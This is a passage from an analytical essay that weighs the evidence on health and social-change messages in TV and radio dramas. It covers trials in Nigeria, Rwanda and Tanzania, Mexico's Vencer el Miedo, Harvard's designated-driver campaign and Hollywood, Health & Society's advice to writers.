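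The objection about services is harder to answer. Between 1993 and 1997, the share of people with family planning in their village rose by 33 percentage points in the broadcast area and by 14 in Dodoma. The researchers adjusted for this as well. A defender can also argue that services could explain the result only if they had expanded faster just as the serial began, but that timing would not be surprising, since the government had adopted a national population policy in 1992 and the serial was there to support it.

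Dodoma was the only comparison area, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that. If its clinics ran short of pills in 1994, the resulting drop in pill use would look like an effect of not having the serial, however many households the researchers interviewed.

The serial probably did bring people to clinics, but even 10 points seems high for its effect on reported use. Only 53 per cent of people in the broadcast area had heard at least one episode by 1995. If the effect came entirely through listeners, nearly one in five of them would have had to take up family planning, far more than the 1 or 2 per cent Rogers expected such programmes to change. Singhal and Rogers (2004), in *The Status of Entertainment-Education*, nevertheless state that the serial convinced several hundred thousand adults to adopt HIV prevention. *Entertainment-Education and HIV/AIDS Prevention* (2000) reports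 those outcomes from the same field experiment, so it relies on the same single comparison area.

### Dramas in randomised trials

In 2012 GiveWell found only one randomised trial of broadcasts about family planning and HIV. The radio programmes in that trial were not dramas, and they came with home visits, counselling and free condoms. Economists and political scientists have since run many trials of dramas.

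The best-known trial, summarised by the research network J-PAL, took place in south-western Nigeria, where Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera tested *MTV Shuga*, a television series about young people, sex and HIV. They recruited 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 and randomly assigned 80 screening sites to show one of two series. At 54 sites, the audience watched all eight episodes of the third season of *MTV Shuga* in two sittings a week apart. At the other 26, people watched *Gidi Up*, a series for the same age group with no educational content. The researchers first measured the effects eight months later.

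Viewers of *Shuga* scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on knowledge of HIV, a small difference, and their attitudes towards people with HIV were 0.10 standard deviations better. In the comparison group, 8.6 per cent said they had taken an HIV test, and *Shuga* raised that share by 2.5 percentage points. To avoid relying on self-reports, the researchers also handed out vouchers for a free test. In the comparison group, 3.3 per cent used the voucher. *Shuga* nearly doubled that share, adding 3.1 percentage points, or about three viewers in every hundred.

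Women who had watched *Shuga* were also less likely to have chlamydia, by 1.7 percentage points from a base of 3.1 per cent. A medical test is better evidence than self-reported sexual behaviour, but these rates would mean fewer than 50 positive results even if every woman in the trial had been tested, so a handful more or fewer would change the finding. Infection among men did not fall. Viewers were 3.3 percentage points more likely to report that they did not have several partners, but they did not report using condoms more. In a game where they could choose between condoms and cash of the same value, they made the same choices as non-viewers.

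A harder test took place in Rwanda with *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio drama about two villages whose story followed the lead-up to the 1994 genocide without naming Hutu or Tutsi. Its makers wanted listeners to understand how violence builds up and how people recover from trauma. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a drama about health. In each community, 40 adults met once a month for a year to listen to four episodes at a time on a portable stereo, with drinks.

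The drama failed to teach its lessons. Listeners were no more likely than the comparison group to believe that violence builds gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. In group discussions, listeners blamed violence on "evil people" more often than the comparison group did, the very idea the writers were trying to correct. Many Rwandans had lived through the violence and had their own view of how it happened.

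People's sense of how one ought to behave did change. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have only about a 40 per cent chance after a year of listening to *Musekeweya*. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should voice disagreement and talk about painful experiences.

Paluck then observed how participants behaved at a farewell party, where the researchers gave each community the stereo and a set of tapes and left the group to decide how to share them. In the health communities, someone would propose handing the stereo to the local authority and everyone would agree, while people in the *Musekeweya* communities argued. The researchers counted seven dissenting opinions across the six *Musekeweya* groups and one across the six health groups, with the same ratio for remarks about the group's ability to cooperate. The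 participants thought the study was over, so they had little reason to change their behavior for the researchers.

Paluck concludes that campaigns against prejudice may do better to target norms than beliefs. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only six pairs of communities. The line between norms and beliefs is also blurry. She counts "It is naive to trust" as a norm, but it could as easily be a personal opinion. Agreement with the one statement purely about other people, "There is mistrust in my community", did not change. Since everyone listened in a group, we also can't separate the effect of the drama from the effect of seeing one's neighbours approve of it.

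Donald Green, a political scientist who helped conceive the Rwanda experiment, reviews the field in Frank and Falzone's collection. He and his collaborators found 30 randomised trials in real-world settings. Almost all the published trials report at least one statistically significant effect, although researchers who measure enough outcomes can expect to find one by chance. The effects are rarely large and tend to be limited to the drama's subject. Some in Green's own experiments were very narrow.

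In Uganda his team organised free film festivals and showed three five-minute dramas in the breaks. Some villages saw dramas about teachers who don't turn up to school. Eight months later, 59 per cent of people there favoured organising or joining some collective response, compared with 54 per cent in villages that had seen dramas on other subjects. Another set encouraged people to report violence against women. Eight months later viewers were more willing to do so, but their views on whether a husband may beat his wife had not changed.

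In Tanzania, researchers cut a 20-hour radio serial about forced marriage to two hours and played it in villages the original broadcast had not reached. They randomly assigned 30 villages to hear either this version or a drama about HIV stigma. Two weeks later, people who had heard the marriage drama were more likely to say that a girl should choose her own husband. Their views on men's authority over women had not changed.

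Green also shows why studies that question viewers right after a film are a poor guide. In a second test of the absenteeism dramas, his team showed them on tablets and asked for viewers' opinions immediately. The effects were more than twice as large as those found two months after the festivals.

Trials have a blind spot of their own, since the organisers get people to watch. La Ferrara, one of the economists behind the *Shuga* trial, has a simple model that makes the problem clear. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, supposes that a person has *T* hours and spends *h* of them watching television. If *e* is the amount of education in the programmes, the social outcome is

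*Y* = *m*(*e*) × *h* + (*T* − *h*).

Here *m*(*e*) is how much an hour of viewing contributes compared with an hour of anything else. It rises with *e*, because more teaching has more effect on whoever is watching. But *h* falls as *e* rises, because people mostly watch to be entertained. Past a certain point, adding a lesson loses more effect through people switching off than it gains from those who stay. A trial that brings people to a screening holds *h* roughly fixed, so it measures *m*(*e*) but misses the people who would have changed channel. The makers of *Hum Log* learned about such people from viewers' complaints.

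Most trials also don't show that a story works better than a plain explanation, because the comparison group usually gets a drama about something else. Green knows of only a few direct tests, all on health. In one, women learned more about cervical cancer from an 11-minute film when it told a story. In another, four-minute clips about pandemic flu were more informative without a story. He has found no direct test on a contested social attitude, where people are most likely to argue back and a story should have the greatest advantage.

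### *Vencer el Miedo*

In 2020 Televisa, the network that had turned down Sabido's last proposals, broadcast a new telenovela built on his method. *Vencer el Miedo* ("Overcome the Fear") ran for 47 episodes and averaged 3.5 million viewers a night. Its teenage heroine has unprotected sex with an unreliable boyfriend and catches chlamydia. A doctor advises her to use a condom as well as another contraceptive. Her older brother, a single father, slowly learns to talk to his daughter about sex.

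For *Overcome the Fear (Vencer el Miedo)*, Montoya, Plant and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,640 adolescents and 820 parents in Mexico's five largest metropolitan areas after the drama's last episode. Nearly half of them had watched regularly, but this share reflects the researchers' quotas and doesn't measure the size of the audience. Adolescent viewers had higher odds than non-viewers of having looked for information about contraception (an odds ratio of 1.67, where 1 means no difference). The ratio for having used a condom together with another method was 1.77, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 3.05. Parents who watched had higher odds than those who didn't of having talked to their children about sex (1.69) and condoms (1.57).

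These effects look much bigger than *Shuga*'s, but viewers chose for themselves whether to watch. Parents who already talk to their teenagers about sex are more likely to watch a telenovela about it. Viewing parents were also more likely to have discussed abstinence, even though they held less favourable attitudes towards it than non-viewers. We would expect this if talkative families were drawn to the programme, though the programme may also have got families talking in general. The survey had no baseline that could settle this. Its questions covered the previous three months, which for the earliest interviews began before the first episode. Montoya and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences and acknowledge that a survey taken at a single time limits what they can infer about causes.

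The telenovela's hotline provides better evidence. Each episode ended with a cast member giving the number of a counselling service. *From Watching to Calling* (2023) tracks 11,878 calls to it and looks for changes in how many people called, and who they were, after key moments in the plot. The results support Sabido's emphasis on transitional characters who resemble the audience. A sudden change after a particular scene is hard to attribute to the kind of family that watches telenovelas, since the same families were watching the week before. However, a call does not show that someone changed their sexual behaviour, and calls did not rise sharply when Green and his collaborators tested hotline numbers on ordinary telenovelas.

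### What changes, and for how long

The trials did not show the sequence that campaign planners often expect, in which audiences first learn something, then change their attitudes, and only then act. Rwandans changed their behaviour but not their beliefs. Tanzanians already knew about contraception, so a serial could hardly teach them that it existed, but it could show them a couple discussing it. Specific knowledge increases readily where people lack it. In Nigeria, only 12.9 per cent of the comparison group knew that an HIV test must wait three months after possible exposure, and *Shuga* added 4.9 percentage points.

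Behaviour can change just as readily when it consists of one small act, as with *Hum Log*'s eye donation cards. Using a voucher or going for a test takes an afternoon. Condom use is harder to change because a couple has to agree on it every time. It did not change in Nigeria, and *Vencer el Miedo*'s viewers did not report more of it than non-viewers, although most sexually active adolescents in that survey already used condoms.

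Dramas shift attitudes by a few points on the exact question they raise, but don't change the underlying convictions. The evidence on whether they change perceived norms is mixed. Evidence from Rwanda suggests they do, but half of the *Shuga* sites also showed clips about what other young people in the area believed, and the clips did not add to the series' effect on attitudes towards HIV.

Effects were still present eight months after viewing, the longest gap measured in the *Shuga* trial and Green's experiments. That is encouraging for dramas that lasted between 15 minutes and three hours. Paluck measured norms at the end of the listening year and left open whether they would last. In Tanzania's original broadcast area, reported use of family planning among married women rose by only 2 more points between 1995 and 1997 while the serial was still on the air, apparently because the people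 who were going to respond had done so in the first two years.

Much longer exposure might do more. La Ferrara and two colleagues studied Brazil, where the Globo network's soap operas reached different towns at different dates between the 1960s and the 1990s. Globo wanted ratings and had no campaign to run, but 72 per cent of the main female characters under 50 in its soaps had no children and 20 per cent had one. La Ferrara reports that women in places that could receive Globo had fewer children than they otherwise would have, an effect about as large as that of 1.6 more years of school. Towns that got the signal early may have differed from the others in ways the researchers missed. No randomised trial has reproduced a change in core attitudes on that scale, as Green notes, but none has kept people watching for years.

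## The designated-driver campaign on American television

Jay Winsten, an assistant dean at the Harvard School of Public Health and director of its Center for Health Communication, called his campaign the Harvard Alcohol Project. He asked far less of a script than Sabido, who planned for months of episodes. Winsten wanted a character at a party to turn down a drink because he was driving.

The practice he promoted has three steps, according to a pilot study for NHTSA, the federal traffic safety agency. A group must choose its driver before anyone starts drinking, the driver must drink no alcohol, and the same person must then drive. If any step fails, someone who has been drinking may end up at the wheel, perhaps still claiming to be the designated driver.

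### A pilot in Boston

In 1985 a drunk driver killed Dennis Kauff, a popular reporter at the Boston station WBZ-TV. Harvard Gazette's *Life of the party* describes how Winsten and the WBZ anchor John Henning got the city's press to keep covering drunk driving until the state legislature passed tough new penalties. Winsten also invited journalists, judges, lawyers and scientists to working lunches at his centre. The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Alcohol Project* reports that these lunches led to one of the country's first designated-driver programmes, which WBZ and more than 200 Massachusetts restaurants sponsored from 1986. Waiters explained the idea to customers and gave free non-alcoholic drinks to anyone who agreed to stay sober and drive the others home.

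Winsten later called Massachusetts the "proof of concept" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Remembering tragedy that prompted ‘Designated Driver’ campaign*). He meant that the idea had caught on there, which doesn't tell us whether fewer people drove drunk. The new penalties would have made that hard to establish.

The custom came from Scandinavia. *Transportation and Alcohol Service Policies* cites a 1986 study by Snortum, Hauge and Berger, who estimated that 76 per cent of Norwegian drinking groups always kept one person sober to drive and only 4 per cent never did. Among American groups, 12 per cent always did, nearly half sometimes did and 42 per cent never did, though the American figures are rough because the response rate was only 58 per cent. The campaign gave a name and some prestige to something many Americans already did now and then, so Harvard's description of the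 designated driver as a new concept in the United States is not quite accurate.

In a March 1987 Gallup poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Curbs on Drunk Driving*, 91 per cent of people who went to social events with alcohol wanted their friends to use designated drivers. Winsten's explanation was that Americans had heard the message about drunk driving and agreed with it, but many didn't want to give up drinking with friends, and taking turns as the driver meant they didn't have to. His team's focus groups showed that people had to see the sober driver as part of the evening's fun and not as a bystander, so the campaign's slogan was "The designated driver is the life of the party."

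### Twenty-five weeks in Hollywood

Winsten founded the national project in December 1987, and foundations gave it $1 million over three years. His most useful ally was Grant Tinker, a television producer and former chairman of NBC. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project*, Tinker led the recruitment of an advisory board of Hollywood figures, who gave the project access to writers, producers, directors and actors. Harvard staff then spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood and met about 250 people, one at a time. They held the meetings themselves because they thought using a public relations agency might damage their credibility. The board of the Writers Guild of America, West unanimously endorsed the strategy, and the board of the Screen Actors Guild endorsed the campaign.

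By the launch in the autumn of 1988, 13 studios had agreed to encourage their writers to take part. These studios made 70 per cent of prime-time network entertainment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program*. The agreements didn't guarantee lines in scripts, and Winsten expected even sympathetic writers to forget. His staff bought billboards on Sunset Strip and aerial advertising over the beaches at Malibu, and supplied studios with posters and table cards for holiday parties. Winsten counts a dozen such tactics in his 2009 HuffPost account, *The Designated Driver Campaign*, and says that without them people were unlikely to act on their good intentions. One of the posters ended up on the set of the Boston bar comedy *Cheers*.

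### A line or two of dialogue

Winsten gave writers three examples of what he wanted. A guest arriving at a party could say "No thanks, I'm driving", a couple could discuss who was driving that night, or several young people could decide to share a taxi. The last example has no designated driver, so the original request was somewhat broader than the slogan. Winsten stressed that he was asking for help and that writers were free to do as they liked.

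A line like this can't teach much, because the guest at the party doesn't explain why drink impairs driving or struggle with the decision, and nobody argues with him. Winsten intended this because he was aiming at a social norm, and a refusal that nobody remarks on looks normal. He expected the effect to be "gradual, incremental and ultimately far-reaching".

Over four seasons, more than 160 prime-time episodes addressed the subject, including episodes of *Cheers*, *L.A. Law* and *The Cosby Show*. It was the main topic of 25 of them, according to a 1999 article in *The American Prospect*, so the rest had a subplot, a scene or a line. That is about 40 episodes a season across three networks. Someone who watched a tenth of prime-time programming would have seen roughly four a year, or a few more if they liked the biggest hits.

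*Growing Pains*, an ABC family comedy, probably gave drunk driving its most elaborate treatment of the campaign's first season. In January 1989 the producers introduced Sandy, a charming college student played by Matthew Perry, as a boyfriend for the family's teenage daughter, Carol. They included a scene in his first episode to show that he liked to drink. In April he crashed his car while drunk. Viewers saw him sitting up in a hospital bed, joking that with so many tubes and wires in him he could get HBO, and two scenes later they learned that he had died. The episode ended with a printed statement that alcohol-related accidents had injured or killed 31 people while it was on. ABC planned to follow it with public service advertisements about drinking and driving, featuring two of the show's teenage stars.

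The producers gave viewers three months to become fond of Sandy before anything happened to him, much as Sabido would have. But they taught the danger of drunk driving more than how to avoid it. Winsten praised the episode for breaking through young people's belief that drinking and driving could never hurt them.

He may have had little to do with it. Executive producer Steve Marshall said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Growing Pains’ Takes a Surprising Turn* that the idea came from discovering that his 14-year-old daughter had been experimenting with drink. The series had covered suicide and cocaine in earlier seasons, and its makers were looking for the next issue. Other organisations were also lobbying writers. According to MacMinn (1992), in *Television*, the Entertainment Industries Council was sending producers and writers its own list of drunk-driving tips, which included designated drivers.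 We can't assume, then, that Harvard brought about every episode on the subject.

The scripts were also only part of the campaign. At Harvard's request, ABC, CBS and NBC each made public service advertisements encouraging people to use designated drivers, and showed them often in prime time. The three networks had never before run simultaneous campaigns of their own with the same message. The industry estimated that it donated more than $100 million of airtime a year. The campaign also received news coverage, as well as endorsements from Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton, police departments and professional sports leagues.

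### The case for an effect

The phrase "designated driver" certainly spread. Gallup found in 1989 that 67 per cent of adults had noticed it on network television, and in 1991 it entered the *Random House Webster's College Dictionary*. The stronger evidence concerns what people did, and most of it comes from roadside breath tests, Roper Organization polls and counts of deaths.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
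|---|---|---|
| Drivers with alcohol in their blood, weekend nights | 25.9% (1986) | 16.9% (1996) |
| Drivers who called themselves designated drivers, weekend nights | 5% (1986) | 24.7% (1996) |
| Adults who had ever been a designated driver | 29% (1989) | 37% (1991) |
| Frequent drinkers whom a designated driver had ever driven home | 43% (1989) | 54% (1991) |
| Alcohol-related traffic deaths | 23,641 (1988) | 17,699 (1992) |

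Koh and Yatsko consider the roadside survey the strongest evidence. Researchers stopped a national sample of drivers on weekend nights, when people drink most, and asked them to take a confidential breath test. About 95 per cent agreed. A breath test doesn't depend on what drivers remember or admit. The share of drivers calling themselves designated drivers is less reliable, because the campaign had popularised the term. Someone who drove friends home sober in 1986 might not have known the term, but by 1996 almost everyone did, so part of the rise from 5 to 24.7 per cent could come from people applying it to something they already did.

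About two-thirds of the designated drivers in 1996 had no alcohol in their blood. If that proportion was similar ten years earlier, the share of drivers who were both designated and completely sober grew by around 13 percentage points, while the share who had been drinking fell by 9. The increase in sober designated drivers could explain the whole fall if most of the additional ones would otherwise have had a drink before driving, but many of them probably wouldn't have.

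The Roper polls have a different problem because they asked whether people had ever been a designated driver. A person's answer to that can only change from no to yes, so the figure would have risen between 1989 and 1991 even if Americans had used designated drivers at a constant rate. Both polls also came after the campaign had started, so neither gives a baseline. They are more useful for showing who took part. Isaac's *Media Approaches to the Persistent Drinking Driver* breaks down the answers by how much people drank. Designated drivers had driven home 54 per cent of those who had five or more drinks a week, compared with 35 per cent of lighter regular drinkers and 21 per cent of occasional ones. The people who most needed a lift were therefore the most likely to have had one, though the polls don't show how often.

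Deaths are the most important outcome, and other traffic deaths offer a rough comparison. Between 1988 and 1992, alcohol-related traffic deaths fell by 25 per cent, while other traffic deaths fell by only 5 per cent. Safer cars, better roads and faster ambulances should have reduced both kinds of death. If alcohol-related deaths had also fallen by 5 per cent, there would have been about 4,800 more in 1992. Something related to drinking must explain most of that gap, but the television campaign is only one of several possible causes.

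The American Prospect reported the project's larger claim that the designated-driver campaign had saved many of the 50,000 lives spared by the end of 1998. That number appears to be the sum of each year's drop in deaths from the 1988 level, which was about 5,900 in 1992 and 7,400 in 1997. If so, it includes lives saved for any reason.

### Other explanations

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), founded in 1980, had been changing the law for most of the decade before Winsten reached Hollywood. Most leaders of its state chapters had personal experience of the harm drunk drivers do. The National Academies' *Getting to Zero Alcohol-Impaired Driving Fatalities* (2018) cites research that attributes the chapters' success to this personal authority and to hard lobbying. Between 1981 and 1986 the states passed 729 laws on drinking and driving, and deaths dropped sharply. Most increases in the minimum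 drinking age came between 1984 and 1987.

Winsten's best argument is the order of events. The laws were largely in place by 1988, but alcohol-related deaths had not fallen since 1985, and press attention had faded. If the laws had already had most of their effect, something else must have started the next decline, and the timing of the designated-driver campaign fits.

The yearly figures make the timing look less convincing. Koh and Yatsko report that deaths fell by 20 per cent between 1990 and 1992, so they fell by only about 6 per cent in the campaign's first two years. A norm that spreads gradually could produce this pattern, but so could higher federal taxes on beer and wine, which Congress raised in 1991 for the first time in 40 years. Police were also enforcing the newer laws more strictly, and each year more young drivers had grown up with a drinking age of 21.

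Koh and Yatsko cite a study by Patrick O'Malley and Lloyd Johnston, who found that driving after drinking declined among high school seniors between 1984 and 1997, while disapproval of it rose. They suggested MADD, higher drinking ages and the designated-driver campaign as causes. The decline began four years before Winsten's campaign, so the campaign can't have started it, though it may have kept it going.

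After 1992, deaths levelled off at around 17,000 a year for several years. Koh and Yatsko explain that most of the progress had come from social drinkers, while problem drinkers and alcoholics hardly changed their behaviour. Winsten himself attributes the progress to new laws, stricter enforcement and the campaign. That is reasonable, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

### Scripts and advertisements

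The effect of the scripts is even harder to isolate, because they aired on the same networks as the advertisements, on the same evenings, over the same years and across the whole country. A viewer who saw a character hand over the car keys on *Cheers* could have seen an advertisement with the same message in the next break. Gallup's finding that 67 per cent of adults had noticed the designated driver on television doesn't separate the two effects, since they could have noticed it in a programme or an advertisement.

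The networks could have made an experiment possible by asking their local stations in some cities to hold back the advertisements for a year. Viewers there would have seen the message only in the scripts, much as Dodoma went without *Twende na Wakati*. But William DeJong, research director of Winsten's centre at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson at the launch that the centre would monitor attitudes but not carry out "a full-blown investigation". He thought critics of media campaigns looked too soon for changes in behaviour, and cited smoking as a norm the media had helped to shift over many years.

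The advertisements probably reminded most viewers more often than the scripts did. The scripts may still have been important, because a favourite character may be more persuasive than an announcer, and the novelty of Hollywood's involvement put the launch on the front page of The New York Times. But the designated driver is a precedent for a national publicity campaign that included television scripts, so we can learn very little from it about what the scripts would have achieved without the rest of the campaign.

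### Do designated drivers reduce drunk driving?

In 2005 a team led by CDC scientists published a systematic review of programmes that promote designated drivers. CDC's *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Promotion Programs to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving is Unknown* summarises it. The only study of a mass media campaign that met the reviewers' criteria came from Australia. After that campaign, the share of people who said they always chose a designated driver rose by 13 percentage points, but there was no significant drop in self-reported drunk driving or riding with drunk drivers.

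The reviewers also looked at bars that offered designated drivers free drinks, food or admission, as the Boston restaurants had. In seven studies, the typical gain was 0.9 designated drivers per bar per night. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend either kind of programme.

The reviewers had no acceptable study of the Harvard campaign to assess, and they did not examine whether using a designated driver makes people safer, so their findings don't show that the campaign failed. But the Australian result shows why the Roper polls can't establish whether the campaign reduced drunk driving. People can adopt the practice, and truthfully say so, without driving drunk any less often. They may choose a designated driver on nights when they would have taken a taxi, or choose one who then drinks.

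Some designated drivers do drink. In the 1996 roadside survey, about a third had some alcohol in their blood, roughly twice the rate among all drivers. If the published percentages cover the same people, nearly half of the drivers with any alcohol in their blood that year considered themselves designated drivers. The problem is less serious than these figures make it sound. Designated drivers are by definition out with people who are drinking, so it is unfair to compare them with all drivers, and most had drunk very little. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, in a report to Congress quoted by Koh and Yatsko, reported that 82 per cent had a blood alcohol level of 0.02 per cent or less, and that 95 per cent were below the legal limit of 0.08.

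The other worry is that passengers drink more when they know they have a lift. Isaac, who worked at the Harvard School of Public Health, replied in the 1990s that nobody had offered any empirical evidence for this. Her objection was fair, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that passengers drink the same amount as before. Harvard's current account of the campaign gives its message as "drink in moderation" and take turns driving. In Winsten's 2009 version, the message was only that people who drink should take turns driving, with no mention of how much the others drink.

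The American Prospect reported in 1999 that some NHTSA officials thought only the campaign could explain how far deaths had fallen. The agency's later guidance is much more cautious. NHTSA now notes that 72 per cent of American drivers have served as a designated driver, but it repeats both worries and cites an Australian review that found the evidence on crashes inconclusive. It considers the research on alternative transport for drinkers generally stronger.

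### The argument over alcohol policy

DeJong, one of the campaign's sharpest critics, had worked on it. DeJong and Winsten (1990), in *Use of Mass Media in Substance Abuse Prevention*, urged public health advocates to learn from commercial advertisers. Two years later, he wrote a critique with Lawrence Wallack of the University of California, Berkeley. DeJong and Wallack (1992), in *Role of Designated Driver Program in the Prevention of Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, argued that broadcasters, the alcohol industry and public service groups had concentrated on designated drivers at the expense of everything else. Other alcohol problems, which designated drivers do not prevent, caused the vast majority of the deaths and injuries associated with drinking. They wanted sobriety checkpoints, strict enforcement of the ban on selling alcohol to minors, reform of alcohol advertising, and higher taxes.

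A workshop called by Surgeon General C. Everett Koop had recommended roughly these measures in December 1988, just as the television campaign was getting under way. The alcohol industry opposed several of them but had no reason to oppose the designated driver, which *A Critical Analysis of “Moderation” Advertising Sponsored by the Beer Industry* (DeJong, Atkin and Wallack, 1992) called "a made-to-order idea for the beer industry". The idea made drunk driving a matter for individual drinkers and left the industry's own practices alone. Beer sales were flat or falling at the time, and the Roper Organization had warned the industry that it faced severe regulation if it didn't deal with drunk driving.

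Anheuser-Busch's designated-driver advertisement shows how a brewer could use the idea. Two couples enter a crowded club, one man tosses the other the keys, and the driver announces that he is driving. The rest looks like a beer commercial, and some of the shots came from one. It ends with the company's slogan, "Know When to Say When", which makes little sense for a driver who isn't supposed to drink at all. DeJong and colleagues thought viewers might think some people in the club were drunk, which would reinforce the criticism that a designated driver encourages everyone else to drink heavily.

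Broadcasters had money at stake too. Ray Chavira, who sat on the board of the Latino Council on Alcohol and Tobacco, wrote to the Los Angeles Times in December 1988. His letter, *Ban Booze Ads?* (Chavira, 1988), pointed out that a ban on beer and wine advertisements would threaten the networks' income, while a few lines about designated drivers would not. Laurel Harris of the National Coalition to Prevent Impaired Driving made a similar complaint in a paper from the Transportation Research Board. She accepted that the designated driver had merit, but said the alcohol industry had appropriated the idea because the idea ignored heavy drinking by anyone who wasn't driving.

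Winsten never hid the industry's support. In 2009 he listed brewers and distillers among the campaign's backers and explained that drunk driving gave the industry "a black eye". Harvard's more recent account has nearly the same list but omits the brewers and distillers. He defended the narrow message by saying that nobody could take on all of alcohol abuse at once, so his team had picked one part of the problem where change seemed possible. He and his critics agreed that the campaign threatened no one's profits. He thought this had helped it succeed, while they thought it explained why the networks had preferred it to measures that might have saved more lives.

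It is hard to test whether the designated-driver campaign displaced measures such as tougher penalties and higher alcohol taxes. Massachusetts passed its tougher penalties while Winsten was promoting designated drivers there, and Congress raised alcohol taxes in the middle of the national campaign, so the publicity didn't prevent either measure. People campaigning for such measures might have won more without it, but they might also have had less public attention to work with. The critics have some support from television's treatment of other groups. The National Academies cite research that found MADD's silence on alcohol advertising was key to its success in television news in the 1980s, while a rival group that wanted restrictions on advertising was treated differently.

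DeJong and Wallack wanted people to keep using designated drivers, but as one of several ways to avoid driving drunk, alongside taxes and enforcement to reduce heavy drinking itself. The figures after 1992 give their argument some support, since taxes and enforcement were meant to reach the problem drinkers whom Koh and Yatsko describe as resistant to the campaign.

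## Hollywood, Health & Society and advice to writers

Jay Winsten went to Hollywood with a message he wanted on the air, whereas HH&S began with writers who were tired of being lobbied and took their questions to the CDC instead. The CDC wanted an outside partner to answer them, and a university centre in Los Angeles suited the job because it was close to the writers and had nothing to promote to them.

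The CDC also had its own aims. Its surveys suggested that viewers already got health information from drama. The Communication Initiative reports that in 1999, 48 per cent of regular soap opera viewers said they had learned something about disease from a storyline, and 34 per cent said they had acted on one. However, people are poor judges of where they learned things, and the CDC was sometimes careless with its figures. The CDC's *Delivering Public Health Messages through Popular Entertainment* (2007) first gives 88 per cent as the share of Americans who watch prime-time television at least a few times a month, then, later on the same page, as the share who learn about health from television.

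Reaching viewers through television drama was also cheap. Stations don't have to show free public service announcements in prime time, and they often run them late at night. The CDC estimated that its outreach cost about $6,000 per episode, while 30 seconds of advertising during the hospital drama *Grey's Anatomy* cost more than $352,000. One episode spent three minutes on unequal health care, and the same amount of advertising time would have cost over $2 million. But the CDC could have chosen every word of an advertisement, and the show's writers might have covered the subject without any help.

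### From a phone call to an episode

The Communication Initiative describes how HH&S handled an enquiry from a writer named Harden, who was working on a story about organ donation. Staff sent him online resources and arranged a phone call with a transplant surgeon. The surgeon told him that the United States has no black market in organs and suggested that the episode emphasise the shortage of donors instead. He also gave Harden some statistics and described real cases he could dramatise.

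The finished episode, "Harvest" of the crime drama *Numb3rs*, still involved an illegal trade in organs, but its main characters also discussed why donation matters. The surgeon's advice may have helped to add that conversation.

HH&S also approaches writers who haven't asked it anything. It produces illustrated tip sheets and holds panels where writers meet experts and people with direct experience of a problem. It takes writers on field trips to learn about subjects such as gang violence and oil pollution. In *Is showbiz good for your health?* (Humphreys and Fleck, 2015), a producer recalls a tour of South Africa organised by Sandra de Castro Buffington, who ran HH&S for five years. Women in Johannesburg told the visitors how they would stand around a house banging pots and pans until a man stopped beating his wife. A writer on the tour later put pot-banging scenes into the American series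 *Touch*.

In 2008 de Castro Buffington introduced the writers of the hospital drama *ER* to Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had helped develop a checklist for preventing mistakes in operations. The writers centred an episode on the checklist, and 10.8 million people watched it. By her account, hospitals including a major one in New York used the episode to persuade surgeons to adopt the checklist. Most viewers had no use for a surgical checklist, so reaching the few who were surgeons mattered far more than reaching a large audience.

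The awards give writers another reason to take up these subjects. The first, in 2000, went to the soap opera *One Life to Live* for a breast cancer story. HH&S renamed them the Norman Lear Awards in 2025, and its *Jay Pharoah to Host 2026 Norman Lear Awards* (2026) lists ten winning series, with subjects ranging from abortion to sleep disorders. The judges consider accuracy, entertainment value and potential benefit to viewers, but they don't measure whether viewers benefited.

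### What the writers keep

HH&S gives up the control over the lesson that the producers of a designed drama would keep. Early in 2005 it held a panel on genetics that gave writers on both *ER* and *Grey's Anatomy* the idea for a breast cancer story. *Entertainment-Education in a Media-Saturated Environment* (Hether, Huang et al., 2008) describes the results. Each series introduced a woman with a BRCA1 gene mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. On *ER* a doctor recommended preventive surgery, while on *Grey's Anatomy* the patient wanted it and several doctors initially opposed it.

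Both women chose surgery, but in the studies that Hether and colleagues cite, between 19 and 50 per cent of carriers had their breasts removed. The National Cancer Institute wanted women to have counselling and consider other options before deciding. Surgery is more dramatic than years of check-ups, so the writers' choice is understandable, but it could give viewers a lopsided idea of what carriers should do.

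Checking a script's facts may not prevent viewers from misunderstanding it, because the plot can have more influence than an accurate fact. Noar and Kennedy (2009), in *HIV/AIDS Prevention Messages*, describe an episode of the comedy *Friends* in which a character becomes pregnant although the couple used a condom. The episode gave condoms' effectiveness as 97 per cent, but more than half of the viewers aged 12 to 17 remembered the episode as saying that condoms often fail. Those who had watched with an adult were more likely than the others to say that condoms are highly effective.

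### What viewers learned

A single storyline can teach a fact to a large audience. KFF, a health policy foundation, worked with the writers of *Grey's Anatomy* on a story about a pregnant woman with HIV. According to the Benton Institute's *Health Content in Entertainment Television*, she learns that with proper treatment she has a 98 per cent chance of having a healthy baby. KFF's *Television as a Health Educator* (2008) reports telephone surveys of regular viewers. The share who knew that treatment made a healthy baby very likely rose from 15 per cent a week before the episode to 61 per cent a week after it, then fell to 45 per cent five weeks later. The study had no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have caused such a large rise in two weeks.

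Viewers also learn false information from dramas. *The Power of Narratives* (Morgan, Movius and Cody, 2009) surveyed people online about organ donation stories in *Numb3rs*, *Grey's Anatomy*, *House* and *CSI: NY*, and found that viewers picked up information from all four, some of it wrong. Morgan had already found that inaccurate stories stop people from registering as donors. Purdue University's *Research spotlights TV portrayal of organ donations, spurs advocates* (2007) reports that her work led to the creation of Donate Life Hollywood, a group that tries to keep myths such as kidney theft out of scripts. The best argument for writer consultation is probably that removing a harmful myth may do more good than adding a helpful line, although no survey of viewers would show it.

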